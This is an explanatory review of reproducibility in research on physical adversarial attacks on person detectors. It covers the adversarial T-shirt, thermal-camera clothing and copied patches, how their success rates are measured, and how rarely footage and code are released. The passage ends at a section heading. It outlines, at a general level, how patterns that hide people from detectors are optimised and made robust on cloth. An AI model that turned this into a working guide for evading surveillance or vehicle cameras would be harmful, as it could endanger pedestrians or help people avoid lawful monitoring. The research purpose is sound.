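# Unreleased data and reproducibility in research on attacks against vision systems

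## How attacks on vision systems are tested, and what it means to repeat a test

Vision systems are computer programs that interpret images, for example to read traffic signs for a car or to find people in surveillance footage. Security researchers study how someone could deliberately make these systems fail. Typically they print a pattern, put it on a sign or a shirt, film it, run the system on the video and report how often it failed. Many publish this failure rate and a few still frames, but not the video. How well others can check the result, repeat the test or compare the attack with another depends on which materials are missing.

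### The basic terms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, two groups independently found an effective way to make such inputs in 2013. They treated the attack as an optimisation problem and used the model's gradients to find the small changes to an input that would make the model's answer most wrong.

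Early attacks edited pixels in an image file. In a physical attack, the attacker changes an object before the camera records it. NIST's examples include printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers on road signs. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, computed to mislead a model, that the attacker places on or near an object. One photograph of a working patch proves little, because the danger depends on whether the patch still works when viewpoint, distance and surroundings change, as Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out in *AdvScene*. They add that filming the same patch along many camera paths is laborious, hard to reproduce and, around traffic, often unsafe.

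The model under attack is usually a classifier or a detector. A classifier gives a whole image one label, such as "stop sign". A detector finds the objects in a scene, draws a box around each, and gives each box a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold, and the detector discards boxes that score below it. NIST regards detectors as the harder target because the attacker has to defeat many candidate boxes of different sizes at once. But to hide a person from the detector, the attacker only has to lower that person's score below the threshold, so the choice of threshold affects every result of this kind.

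Researchers summarise a test as an attack success rate. For classifiers, *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of the field, defines this as the number of adversarial examples that the model misclassifies divided by the number tried. There is no single rule for calculating the rate for detectors. In *Evading Real-Time Person Detectors by Adversarial T-shirt*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) divide the number of frames in which the attack worked by the number tested. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), a study of clothing designed to hide people from detectors that use heat cameras, divides the number of undetected people by the number marked in the images. It counts a detection only if its score reaches 0.7 and the area shared by its box and the marked box is more than half of the area they cover together.

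The thermal study also has a control. In its digital test, simulated people in ordinary clothing produced a "success" rate of 4.65%. A random pattern raised it to 38.19% and the optimised pattern to 86.38%. A reader who saw only the last figure would credit the optimisation with much that a random pattern can achieve. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, include a control in the rate itself. They first cover the spot with a plain gray square, keep only the images in which the model still finds the person, and then count how many of those the adversarial patch causes the model to get wrong. They do this because anything on a person's chest hides part of the person, and the ordinary rate counts this as an effect of the attack. Two papers can therefore report different percentages for equally strong attacks.

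### One shirt, from the first footage to the final score

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of over 150 papers, divides a physical attack into four steps: compute the pattern, manufacture it, capture it with a sensor, and attack the model with what the sensor captured. Each step produces something that another team might want. The T-shirt of Xu and colleagues is a good example, though a dated one. Its targets, YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, were leading detectors in 2019. Researchers today test on successors such as YOLO26 and on vision-language models, which find an object from a written request.

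The team started with short training videos of people moving about in a shirt with a checkerboard on it. Cloth wrinkles as the wearer moves, so a pattern computed for a flat surface tends to fail on a body. The team tracked the checkerboard's 8 by 16 grid of points from frame to frame and used their shifts to fit a smooth warp, called a thin plate spline, that bends any other image the way the cloth bent. They marked the four corners of the shirt area by hand. They also compared 960 pairs of digital and printed colours, since the printer and the phone camera both change colours.

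The results depend a good deal on this footage. In the October 2019 draft, the team's digital success rate against YOLOv2 was 79% with the warp and 52% without it. An outsider who lacks the videos, the hand-marked corners or the colour pairs cannot recompute the same pattern, even with the team's code.

Even the size of the training set is hard to determine without the video files to count. In the main text of the published version, Xu and colleagues report 40 training videos with 2,003 frames from four scenes, plus 10 more videos for the digital test. Their appendix lists five scenes and reaches 2,003 frames by adding 30 training videos (1,469 frames) to the 10 digital test videos (534 frames). The appendix is probably right, because the draft also gives 30 and 10. If the team had trained on all 40 videos, the digital test would have measured the pattern partly on frames used to train it.

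Next came the pattern. A program pasted a trial image onto the shirt in the training frames, bent it with the warp, varied scale, brightness, contrast and noise at random, and ran the detector. Then it adjusted the image to lower the detector's confidence, and went through this 5,000 times. Formally, the program looked for the pattern δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(x'_i)\big]+\lambda\, g(\delta)$$

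where M is the number of frames, x′ᵢ is frame i with the pattern on the shirt, and t stands for the warps and random variations over which the program averages. The function f is, roughly, the highest "person" score of any box that overlaps the wearer. The function g measures how jagged the pattern is, and λ sets how much jaggedness counts. With λ at 1, the pattern succeeded in 82% of digital frames and 51% of physical ones. With λ at 3 the figures were 74% and 57%. The smoother pattern looked worse on the computer and worked better on cloth, presumably because a camera blurs fine detail, so a team that went by the digital score alone would have printed the wrong shirt.

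This step produces a pattern file, together with the code and settings that made it. Without the file, other groups have to copy the pattern from the published paper. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, and another group did it for *Area is all you need* (2023) by zooming in on the figure in the PDF. The copy may differ from the original in resolution and colour, and nobody can measure the difference without the original.

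The shirt is the only product that cannot be downloaded. Fabric, ink, size and the position of the print all affect what the camera records, so even a team with the right file is testing a different object. Close photographs of the original shirt, and the colour measurements, would at least let that team see how far its own print differs from the original.

The team then filmed the shirt in use. The published version uses 24 physical test videos, which the team recorded with an iPhone X and resized to 416 by 416 pixels. There are six each from an elevator, a hallway, a street and an indoor location absent from the training footage. Together they contain 928 frames, about 39 per video. Phones usually record around 30 frames a second, so the team kept only some of the frames unless the videos lasted little more than a second. It may have selected them by a regular rule, such as taking every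 fifth frame. The full recordings would show whether it did, as well as how the wearer moved and what the scene looked like when the attack failed.

The success rate depends heavily on what the people in the video do. In additional tests with five new people, Xu and colleagues found a success rate of 63% for running, 53% for crouching and 32% for sitting. The rate also differed by location, at 73% in an office and 54% at a crossroad. More sitting in the test videos would have lowered the overall success rate with no change to the shirt.

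Researchers must mark where the people are in each frame before they can count failures. Hu and colleagues labeled 192 frames per garment by hand. When two people share a frame and only one wears the adversarial shirt, as in many of the T-shirt videos, the labels must also identify the wearer. An outsider who gets the footage without the labels has to redraw the boxes and might judge a half-hidden person differently.

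The detector's output for each frame is a list of boxes and scores. Xu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7, so a wearer who scores 0.69 counts as hidden. At that threshold, both detectors still found over 97% of people in normal clothing. This check is important because a high enough threshold would make the detectors miss everyone. Another researcher could redo the count at 0.5 within minutes, without the video, but would need the labels and the full lists of scores, not just the final percentage.

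By that measure, the published shirt scored 57% against YOLOv2 in the physical test and 74% in the digital one, compared with 63% and 79% in the draft. Between the two versions, the team changed the training settings, the number of test videos and apparently the phone (the draft mentions an iPhone 7 Plus in one passage and an iPhone 5 in another). Readers cannot tell from the two texts alone which change lowered the scores.

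### Reproduction, replication and comparison

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as "obtaining consistent results using the same input data", along with the same code, methods and conditions of analysis. To reproduce the T-shirt result, a second team would take the 24 videos, the labels and the scoring code and check whether they also get 57%. A match would show only that the percentage follows from the recordings. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (2023), Olszewski, Lu and colleagues adopt the same definitions for computer security and note that an error in the code will carry over into the reproduction. They found that 60% of the papers they examined came without code.

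The National Academies define a replication as a new study of the same question with newly collected data, whether by the same investigators or by others. Here a team would print a shirt, film new people and repeat the count. A second success would be much better evidence that the attack works than any rerun of the old files. A failure would be harder to interpret. Olszewski and colleagues stress that a failed replication does not necessarily make the original result false, and with a physical attack the cause could be the print, the light, the poses or the camera. The original footage would help narrow down the cause, so missing data also harms replication, though less directly, by making a failure harder to explain.

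The National Academies call a result generalizable if it also holds in contexts or populations that differ from the original one. New detectors are one such context. Liang and colleagues included photographs of people in older adversarial shirts in their data, and each of their eleven current models found the wearer in at least 95% of the 41 held-out photographs. The old patterns failed to generalize to these models, but this test does not show whether they worked against the detectors they were made for.

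Other authors use these words differently, sometimes in reverse. The National Academies note that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society of computer scientists, introduced badges for papers in 2016 that used "replicability" to mean reusing the original authors' materials and "reproducibility" to mean building everything anew. The ACM swapped the two terms in 2020, so the same word in an older computer science paper may mean the opposite. Machine-learning researchers use the words in even more ways. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) sorted 101 papers on reproducibility and found eight different concerns. The main concern was rerunning the original code and data in 16.8% of the papers, and obtaining the same result with different code or data in 15.8%.

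The largest group, 19.8%, dealt with how to decide which of two or more methods is better. For attacks, this means comparison, or scoring two attacks on the same data under the same rules. Comparison is a separate test because a result can pass the others and still be useless for ranking. Suppose two teams each reproduce and replicate their own shirt, one with wearers who sit and the other with wearers who run. Both percentages are sound, but they don't show which shirt is better. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem for one rival. They took an earlier patch that Thys and colleagues had designed for a sheet of cardboard, trained it on their own footage at the same size, and tested it on a shirt, sometimes in the same frame as theirs. It reached 18%, while their own design reached 57%. Liang and colleagues compared models in a similar way. They scored all eleven on the same images under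 one rule, each against a patch computed for it and pasted in digitally, and obtained rates from 9.2% to 78.3%. They released their code and data, so other researchers can add another model to the comparison.

Comparing a new pattern with the original is harder for the shirt. The original pattern already appears in every frame of the 24 test videos that shows the wearer, so a later team cannot test a different one on them. Those videos would allow a comparison of detectors on the same shirt. To compare shirts, the team needs either the checkerboard videos, onto which a program can paste any pattern, or the original pattern file, so that it can print both shirts and film them together. The table lists what each aim requires.

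| Aim | Pattern file | Footage | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Needed to rerun the digital test, but not to rescore the physical test videos | Needed: test videos for the score, checkerboard videos for the pattern | Needed, both to compute the pattern and to score it |
| Replication | Needed to test the same design again, but not if the team computes a new one | Not needed, though the original helps to explain a failure | Useful, but a complete description can take its place |
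| Comparison | Needed to film two shirts side by side | Needed to score two patterns on the same digital frames | Scoring code or an exact rule needed; training code too if the older attack must be retrained |

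## How often data and code are withheld

Nobody appears to have counted how many papers on physical attacks release their test footage. Among related studies, some count how often security researchers release any data or code, one counts how often researchers who attack self-driving cars release code, and one covers a neighbouring field that also works with video of people. The reported rates differ considerably, partly because each team counted something different.

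### Machine-learning papers at security conferences

The fullest count of both data and code comes from Olszewski and colleagues. They searched the 2013 to 2022 proceedings of the four leading academic security conferences, which are ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security. They found 744 papers whose authors trained a machine-learning model and reported a new performance figure for it. Each paper went through two reviews, and the reviewers' agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

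About 36% of the papers used newly collected data that outsiders could not obtain. Another 36% used new data and released it, and the remaining 28% used only data that was already public. The last group matters little for attacks that researchers test on their own footage. Among the papers with new data, only about half released it. Of the 269 papers without available data, 243 gave no reason.

The 36% includes papers with dead links as well as papers whose authors never released anything, because Olszewski and colleagues grouped the two together, so it does not measure withholding alone. Public data can also be insufficient to reproduce a result. Some authors released only a small sample, which helps a reader understand the data but not reproduce the result. One paper cited a dataset that has several versions without specifying which one it used. Another came with raw data but without the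 processing script or the split into training and test sets.

Authors provided code for 298 of the 744 papers. Olszewski and colleagues included code that a paper did not link to if they could find it through a search engine or on the authors' websites. They then tried to run all of it, spending at most an hour getting each artifact (the code, data and other materials behind a paper) to work, and at most ten hours training a model if the authors had not supplied a trained one. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure.

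Of these artifacts, 56% did not run. Another 20% gave the claimed results, which amounts to 59 papers, or 8% of the original 744. A further 4% gave different results, and most of the others ran but lacked settings, files or outputs the team needed for a comparison. Someone who spent more than an hour would surely get more of the code to run, so the 56% is best read as the failure rate for a newcomer who makes a modest effort.

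Released code is sometimes unusable because the data is missing. One repository had clear instructions for every file but none of the collected data, and the scripts for collecting it again required a $1,000 oscilloscope. Similarly, an outsider who has the code for an adversarial shirt but not the footage would need a printer, a camera and some volunteers to recreate it.

Many papers also lack the complete description that researchers would need to replicate the work without the code. Only 312 of the 744 papers fully described their hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the number of passes through the data. Another 165 described them in part, and 267 did not describe them at all.

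These numbers cover machine learning across all of computer security, including malware, passwords and network traffic. Olszewski and colleagues do not give a separate figure for vision, so vision papers could withhold data and code more or less often than the average.

Several members of the same group later studied data alone in *Data to Infinity and Beyond* (Crowder, Lu and colleagues, 2025). From 3,840 papers at seven conferences between 2019 and 2023, they selected the 948 that presented a new dataset as a main contribution. Of these, 451 were quantitative security papers. Authors stated that the data were public in only 30% of the 451, and did not mention availability in 58%. In the rest, they made some other statement, for example that they would share the data on request or release them later.

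The team then checked the 136 security papers that promised public data. It could not get the data for 13 of them, mostly because of empty repositories and broken links, and got only part of it for another 15. That leaves complete data for 108 papers, or 24% of the 451. The two reviewers could not understand 18% of the security datasets they were able to open, often because of unexplained column headings or codes, or thousands of files in no clear order.

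This rate is lower than the one half that follows from Olszewski and colleagues' figures, possibly because Crowder and colleagues counted data as available only if the paper itself said so. They also excluded any dataset made only to train, test or evaluate something else in the paper, unless the authors emphasised the dataset as a contribution in its own right. This exclusion matters more for attack footage, because it would usually cover videos such as tests of an adversarial shirt, where the contribution is the shirt. The authors whom Crowder and colleagues did count had more reason than most to share their data, and only about a quarter of them shared all of it. The rate for test footage is probably lower still, though nobody has measured it.

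Footage of volunteers is also data about people, which security researchers seldom release in full. Olszewski and colleagues cite Hamm and colleagues, who examined 61 user studies (research that surveys or observes people) from three of the same conferences. About half of the papers included the questionnaire, but none included the full responses.

### Attacks on self-driving cars

*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveys 53 papers on attacking or defending the AI components of self-driving cars. The team found most of them by searching the complete paper lists of the leading security, vision, machine-learning and robotics conferences from 2017 to 2021. Among the papers on perception, the part of the system that interprets sensor data, 60% dealt with cameras. For every paper, the team looked for released code both in the text and online.

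Only 7 of the 34 papers from security conferences (about 21%) came with code, compared with over half of the papers from vision and machine-learning conferences. Of the 12 security-conference papers on sensor attacks, only 1 came with code. These attacks interfere with the sensor directly, for example by shining light into a camera or using sound to shake its image stabiliser.

Shen and colleagues do not think security researchers are less willing to share, pointing out that half of the papers on speech-recognition attacks at security conferences came with code. An attack on speech recognition is usually a sound, which anyone can edit and test as a file, whereas an attack on a car's sensors often needs purpose-built hardware. Security conferences publish most of the hardware-based work. Of the 15 papers in the survey that used sensor attacks, only 3 came from vision or machine-learning conferences.

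The explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Excluding the 12 sensor attacks, 6 of the other 22 security papers (27%) had code, which is still only about half the rate at the vision and machine-learning conferences. Some of those 22 papers may also have involved awkward equipment, but other causes, such as different habits in the two communities, could also contribute. The samples are also small, and one more release would have doubled the rate for sensor attacks from 8% to 17%.

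All of these figures cover the release of code, not data. A team could publish its attack code and count among the 7 without releasing any data from its test drives. The vision conferences, where much of the work on adversarial clothing appears, have a better record, but it also covers only code.

### Papers from 2023 to 2025

Sharing has become more common since these surveys. In *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026) used a program they built to find links to artifacts in nearly 9,000 papers published since 2000 at the four leading security conferences. They report a steady increase, with large differences between subfields. An artifact can be code, data or both, so a rise in links does not necessarily mean that more authors release their data.

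For recent years there is also a large collection of the artifacts themselves. Rani and Rossow (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, gathered it for a different purpose, to look for security flaws in code that researchers have published. They began with database records for 2,268 papers that appeared at the same four conferences between 2023 and 2025. The numbers then fell in stages:

| Stage | Number remaining | Share of the 2,268 |
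|---|---|---|
| Papers in the database | 2,268 | 100% |
| Record contains a usable link | 1,916 | 84% |
| Download succeeded | 1,892 | 83% |
| Download contains source code suitable for analysis | 1,388 | 61% |

Rani and Rossow made the most exclusions at the last stage, where they removed 504 downloads. Of these, 327 were just web pages, such as a project's home page, and 12 were empty. A link in a paper is therefore weak evidence that the authors released anything another team could use.

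The 61% and the 40% of papers for which Olszewski and colleagues found code do not show that code sharing has risen by half, because the two groups of papers are too different. Olszewski and colleagues selected machine-learning papers, while the newer collection covers all of computer security. Rani and Rossow also present the 2,268 as records from the *ReproDB* database, not as everything that the four conferences published. *ReproDB* gathers the results of artifact evaluations, in which a conference committee checks whether a paper's materials are available and work. Authors who enter an evaluation already have materials to submit, so the database may contain too many papers with artifacts. On the other hand, a record without a link may be a gap in the database and not a refusal to share. Whether the evaluations make authors share more is a separate question; Olszewski and colleagues found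 no statistically significant change in code availability after USENIX Security introduced them in 2020.

The collection is even less informative about data. Rani and Rossow wanted code to scan, so they dropped 10 artifacts that contained only data. They did not need to check whether the remaining 1,388 included the data behind the paper. A repository with an attack script and no video counts the same as one with the script, the full recordings and the labels. They also did not test whether the code reproduces the published results, so their 61% is not comparable to the 20% success rate in the older study.

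A narrower audit suggests that missing artifacts remain common even where hardware is no obstacle to sharing. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) covers research in which language models check whether suspected software vulnerabilities are real, a subject where nearly all of a team's output is files. In August 2026, the public could access the main artifact for 59 of 104 papers (57%). Two more had seemed available, but they were hosted on a service for anonymous peer review, and the links expired before the auditors could download the files. Three datasets likewise disappeared while Crowder and colleagues were conducting their study. An availability rate therefore holds only for the date it was measured, and is likely to fall for a given set of papers as they age.

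### Research on images and video

None of these counts covers video separately. The closest one that does comes from research on privacy-preserving action recognition, in which programs identify what people in a video are doing while hiding who they are. This field is a useful comparison because its researchers also need recordings of people, though they aim to protect those people rather than deceive a detector.

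*Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* (Ul Amin, Ayaz and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 papers from 2018 to 2026, about 60% of which came without code. Many of the researchers tested on well-known public video datasets, but some used custom or proprietary recordings. The review gives no overall count of these, but its table of 24 methods marks the data for five as wholly or partly proprietary or custom.

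That fraction is uncertain. For one study of face blurring, the review's table names one public video collection and its text names another, so some of the other labels may be wrong too. Researchers who made custom recordings may also have released them. Still, the review suggests that a minority of researchers use their own recordings even in a field with several public video collections. The share is bound to be higher for physical attacks, because no existing collection shows people wearing a newly designed shirt.

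*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) rates the reproducibility of 32 studies of attacks that change one or a few pixels of an image. It bases the rating on code, implementation details and the general transparency of the experiments. The only possible ratings are "yes" and "partial", so the scale can't show how many studies are not reproducible at all. Most of these attacks are carried out on image files, so there is usually no footage to release.

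*Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) covers relevant attacks, including clothing that hides its wearer from both ordinary and infrared cameras. It calls on researchers to report whether an attack persists over time, how it behaves across different types of sensor, and how realistic the clothing or other carrier is. A paper could meet all these requests with tables and a few pictures, without releasing the recordings readers would need to check how long the attack lasted.

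A proper count would not be hard to make, because Shen and colleagues' method of listing every relevant paper from the leading conferences and searching for each one's code would work equally well for video. The difficulty would be deciding what counts as a release. A team that posts a one-minute demonstration clip has released some footage, but nobody can recompute a success rate from it. The count would have to record separately whether each team released its full recordings, labels and control recordings, and whether the links still work.

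## Comparing attacks when the original data are missing

A team that designs a new adversarial shirt usually wants to show that it works better than earlier ones. Without the earlier footage, the easiest way is to compare published success rates. *UV-Attack* (2025), for example, reports rates of 80% to 84% in three filmed scenes, while the T-shirt by Xu and colleagues reached 57%. The higher rates may not mean a more effective attack, because the two teams filmed different people in different places and tested different detectors.

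### How much the test conditions matter

The table compares these two tests with two others. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) tests a camouflage pattern printed on shirts and trousers. *Area is all you need* (Dillon Niederhut) tests a shirt covered with a small repeating pattern.

| Test | What the team filmed | Detector | Score needed to count as found | Success rate |
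|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt of Xu and colleagues | People moving about in an elevator, a hallway, a street and another indoor location | YOLOv2 | 0.7 | 57% |
| *UV-Attack* | About a minute each in a hallway, on a lawn and in a library | Faster R-CNN | 0.5 | 80–84% |
| Hu, Chu and colleagues | Three actors turning in a circle 3 m from the camera, indoors and outdoors | Faster R-CNN | 0.5 | 86% |
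| *Area is all you need* | One person turning slightly, 2 m from the camera, on a sidewalk | YOLOv2 | 0.4 | 89% |

These differences do not all favor the same attack. Xu and colleagues' higher threshold made hiding easier, but their pattern covered only part of the front of a shirt. To rank the four attacks, a reader would need to know how many percentage points each difference added or subtracted, and the papers do not give enough information to calculate this.

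Changing a single condition can greatly affect an attack's results, as the T-shirt's results in different poses and places showed, and a change of scene can even reverse a ranking. For *DePatch*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) printed several teams' patterns on posters, attached them to the fronts of T-shirts and filmed three people. The T-shirt pattern beat the older patch by Thys and colleagues at each of three distances: 22% to 12% at 1.5 m, 67% to 59% at 3 m, and 17% to 0% at 4.5 m. Outdoors, the older patch won by 25% to 8%. Two teams testing the same two posters could therefore publish opposite rankings if one filmed in a hallway and the other on a street.

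*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that success rates on video frames do not allow a fair comparison of patches, because the results also depend on the wearer's pose and clothing, the scene, the lighting, and the patch's location, scale and orientation. It proposes a controlled protocol. The team takes the detector's highest score in each frame and averages these scores for each patch, which removes the need for a threshold. In 2022, Hu, Huang and colleagues had instead plotted the share of people detected at every threshold and reported a mean success rate. Either method helps with differences in threshold, but the other differences in the table remain.

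### What counts as hidden

Teams also disagree about when a detector has found someone. Most count a detector's box only if its intersection over union (IoU) with the box marking the person's position is high enough, usually at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Under this rule, a detector that draws a box around only the wearer's head and shoulders is counted as having missed the wearer.

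Hu, Chu and colleagues scored several patterns against Faster R-CNN in a digital test and varied only this minimum:

| Pattern | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.1 | IoU 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture by Hu, Huang and colleagues | 99.98% | 87.05% | 21.73% | 1.44% |
| Patch by Thys and colleagues | 85.97% | 75.80% | 72.27% | 69.33% |
| New camouflage pattern | 99.52% | 99.40% | 99.21% | 95.18% |

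The 2022 texture ranks first at the usual minimum overlap between the detector's box and the correct one. When the minimum is lowered to 0.1, the texture falls far behind the 2019 patch, because the detector was still drawing boxes on the wearer but placing them badly. The result is credible partly because four of the 2023 paper's six authors also designed the texture, so it counts against their own earlier work.

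Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, use a stricter rule than usual and count an attack as successful only if no box touches the person. They argue that a self-driving car would still brake for a badly placed box. They also report average precision, which measures how completely and accurately a detector finds the people in a set of images, so a lower score means a stronger attack. In one of their tests, an older method called T-SEA does better than their own attack on average precision (35% against 41%). The two tie at 56% on the usual success rate, and their own attack does better under the stricter rule, by 57% to 48%.

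The stricter rule is sensible for cars, but Cao and colleagues also designed their attack to do well under it. The rule is also weaker in crowds, where a box around one pedestrian may touch the next. Hu, Chu and colleagues point out that the minimum of 0.5 prevents this confusion. No single rule suits every purpose, but a later team with the detector's boxes and the marked positions could apply whichever rule it needed. It could not work out the result under a different rule from a published percentage alone.

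### Subtracting the detector's ordinary misses

Detectors sometimes miss people in ordinary clothes, especially people who are far away, partly hidden or badly lit. A raw success rate counts such misses as successes for the attack. *VFACamou* (2026), for instance, which studies adversarial clothing filmed from a drone, defines success as one minus the share of frames in which the detector found the wearer, so it includes any frames in which the detector would have missed the wearer anyway.

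A control recording makes a correction possible. Let s be the success rate and m the rate at which the detector misses the same person, in the same place, without the attack. If every frame missed without the attack is also missed with it, the attack itself accounts for s − m. It could only have made a difference in the remaining 1 − m of the frames, so the corrected rate is

$$\frac{s-m}{1-m}$$

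Suppose attack A has a success rate of 74% and attack B has one of 60%. Team A filmed in a dim parking garage, where the detector misses 40% of people in plain shirts. Of every 100 frames, the detector would have missed the wearer in 40 without the attack, and the attack hid the wearer in 34 of the other 60, or 57%. Team B filmed in a bright hallway, where the detector misses only 2% of people in plain shirts. Its attack hid the wearer in 58 of the other 98 frames, or 59%. Attack B therefore does slightly better once the detector's ordinary misses are excluded, but only someone with the control recordings can make this correction.

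The correction depends on its assumption, however. A bright pattern might make a person easier to find against a dark wall, so that the detector now succeeds in some frames where it would have failed. Let a be the share of the ordinary misses that remain misses when the person wears the pattern. The corrected rate is then

$$\frac{s-a\,m}{1-m}$$

If a is 90% instead of 100%, attack A rises to 63% and again leads B, which stays at 59%. If nothing is known about a, A's true rate could be anywhere from 57% to 100%, and B's from 59% to 61%. The controls therefore show that A's lead was never established, though they do not prove that B is better. They also show that footage with many ordinary misses is a poor basis for any ranking.

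The correction hardly matters for some published attacks. Xu and colleagues' detectors found over 97% of people in normal clothing, so their 57% success rate would fall by about one point at most if the same held in the test videos. Hu, Chu and colleagues filmed clothes with a random camouflage pattern as a control, and the detector never missed the wearer, so their 86% success rate needs no correction.

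The corrected rate also depends on the choice of control. In the thermal-camera study described earlier, the optimized pattern's corrected rate is 86% relative to ordinary clothing but 78% relative to the random pattern. The lower figure is the better estimate of what the optimization added. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) uses the adversarial poster held upside down as a control. It has the same colors, shapes and size as the real attack but performed poorly, so a busy poster alone does not explain the attack's effect.

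Digital tests avoid much of the problem because every image exists with and without the patch. Before adding the patch, Cao and colleagues drop the images in which the detector finds no people. A physical test needs a separate control recording because nobody can film the same moment both with and without the patch.

*DAP* (2023) introduces a patch that resembles an ordinary picture and describes an attempt to separate misses caused by the patch from those caused by the detector within a single test. The wearer sometimes covered the patch by hand, and the team attributed misses during those moments to the detector. They concluded that the patch caused 92% of the misses and the detector 8%. For a rival patch, they attributed 57% of the misses to the patch.

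This is a clever control because the person, place and light stay the same. But according to the formulas in the supplement to the conference version, *DAP* (2024), the 92% is the share of all misses that occurred with the patch in view, not a success rate. It therefore depends on how long the patch was in view. If a useless patch were visible in 900 frames and covered in 100, and the detector missed the person 10% of the time in either case, there would be 90 misses with the patch visible and 10 with it covered. The formula would give 90%, even though the patch had no effect.

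If the DAP patch was visible half the time, the 92% means that misses were about 11.5 times as frequent with the patch as without it, a strong effect. If it was visible 92% of the time, it had no effect. The second case is unlikely given the team's other results, but a reader needs the number of frames of each kind to calculate s and m. The comparison with the rival patch has the same weakness, because it is fair only if both patches were visible for the same share of the time.

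Without the original images, readers cannot resolve a simple discrepancy in a second test in the supplement. The team took 100 photographs of a person holding a printed patch. The table lists success rates of 75% for a smooth print and 65% for a crumpled one, but according to the text, the detector found the person 35% and 45% of the time, which implies success rates of 65% and 55%. Either the table or the text must be wrong, and anyone with the photographs could find out which in a few minutes.

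### Patterns copied from published figures

Many researchers know that they cannot rank attacks by their published percentages, so they retest the older attacks under their own conditions. This works best when the earlier team has released its pattern or code. For example, Hu, Huang and colleagues recomputed the patch by Thys and colleagues from the released code. When neither is available, some researchers copy the pattern from the paper.

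Niederhut did this most openly. He first compared his repeating pattern's rate of 89% with the published rates of two rivals, 63% and 50%. He then noted that the improvement might come from his testing method, so he set out to test rival designs himself, using patterns taken from screenshots of three papers' PDFs.

Each copy involved some guesswork:

- *Adversarial T-shirt*: He printed the pattern on the front of a white shirt at 38 by 20 cm. Judging by the photographs in the paper, this was smaller than the original.
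- *InvisibiliTee*: The paper shows several patterns. Niederhut took the first one in one figure and centered it on each piece of fabric. By his account, the paper's authors had not tested that particular pattern on a real shirt, so he had no original placement to follow.
- *Invisibility Cloak*: He enlarged the pattern to the height of a long-sleeved shirt and mirrored it onto the sleeves.

One person wore each shirt on a residential sidewalk while a Google Pixel 7 filmed at chest height from 2 m away. The wearer turned about 20 degrees to each side over roughly six seconds, which gave about 200 frames per shirt. Niederhut ran YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on the frames and counted a person as detected at a score of 0.4 or more. His control shirt had a black and white checkerboard.

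All three copies scored 0% on all three detectors, as did the checkerboard. His own patterns reached 89% on YOLOv2 and 100% on YOLOv3 when he tested each on the detector he designed it for, so the procedure could register a successful attack.

The nine zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because attacks often fail on detectors other than the one they target. Niederhut's own YOLOv2 pattern also scored 0% on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Only tests on a pattern's intended detector, such as the Invisibility Cloak on YOLOv2 and InvisibiliTee on Faster R-CNN, provide much evidence of whether the copy worked.

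The copies also had some effect that the success rate does not show. On Faster R-CNN, the average score was 0.98 for the checkerboard, 0.79 for InvisibiliTee and 0.73 for the Invisibility Cloak. On YOLOv2, the T-shirt copy lowered the average from 0.83 to 0.75. Xu and colleagues counted a wearer as hidden when the score was below 0.7. Some of Niederhut's frames probably scored between 0.4 and 0.7, so his copy of their shirt might have had a success rate above zero under their rule.

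Cheng and colleagues also tested a copy of the T-shirt pattern, but their result was very different from Niederhut's zero. They extracted this pattern and the Invisibility Cloak pattern from the papers, and used the official code for three other rival patterns. Averaged over all conditions, the poster with the T-shirt pattern scored 32% against YOLOv2. Their own design scored 80%, but two of the patterns from official code scored only 29% and 13%, so a copied pattern can evidently still work. The difference from Niederhut's result could come from the flat poster, the distance, the quality of the copy or the way of counting, since Cheng and colleagues also counted a frame as a success if the box was badly placed.

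In Cheng and colleagues' digital test, the copied patterns did much worse than the others. On INRIA, a public set of pedestrian photographs, their own design reduced the detector's average precision to 18%, and the patch by Thys and colleagues reduced it to 19%. The T-shirt pattern reduced it only to 55% and the Invisibility Cloak pattern to 57%. Cheng and colleagues attributed the poor results to training data. They had trained their own pattern on INRIA, while the T-shirt team had used a private dataset and the Invisibility Cloak team a modified version of COCO, another public collection.

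The explanation is reasonable, but Cheng and colleagues' other results fit it only partly. If unfamiliar images were the main problem, the Invisibility Cloak pattern should have done relatively well on COCO, but it came last of the six attacks they tested there, with an average precision of 65%. The quality of the copy may also be a cause, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

Results may not be comparable even when papers use the same public images. For YOLOv2 on INRIA, *DAP* reports an average precision of 26% with the T-shirt pattern and 2% with the patch by Thys and colleagues, while *DePatch* reports 55% and 19%. One likely reason is that the teams pasted the patterns onto people at different sizes. When the DAP team doubled the scale of its own patch from 0.3 to 0.6 relative to the person, average precision on another detector fell from 59% to 7%.

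### Defenses without code

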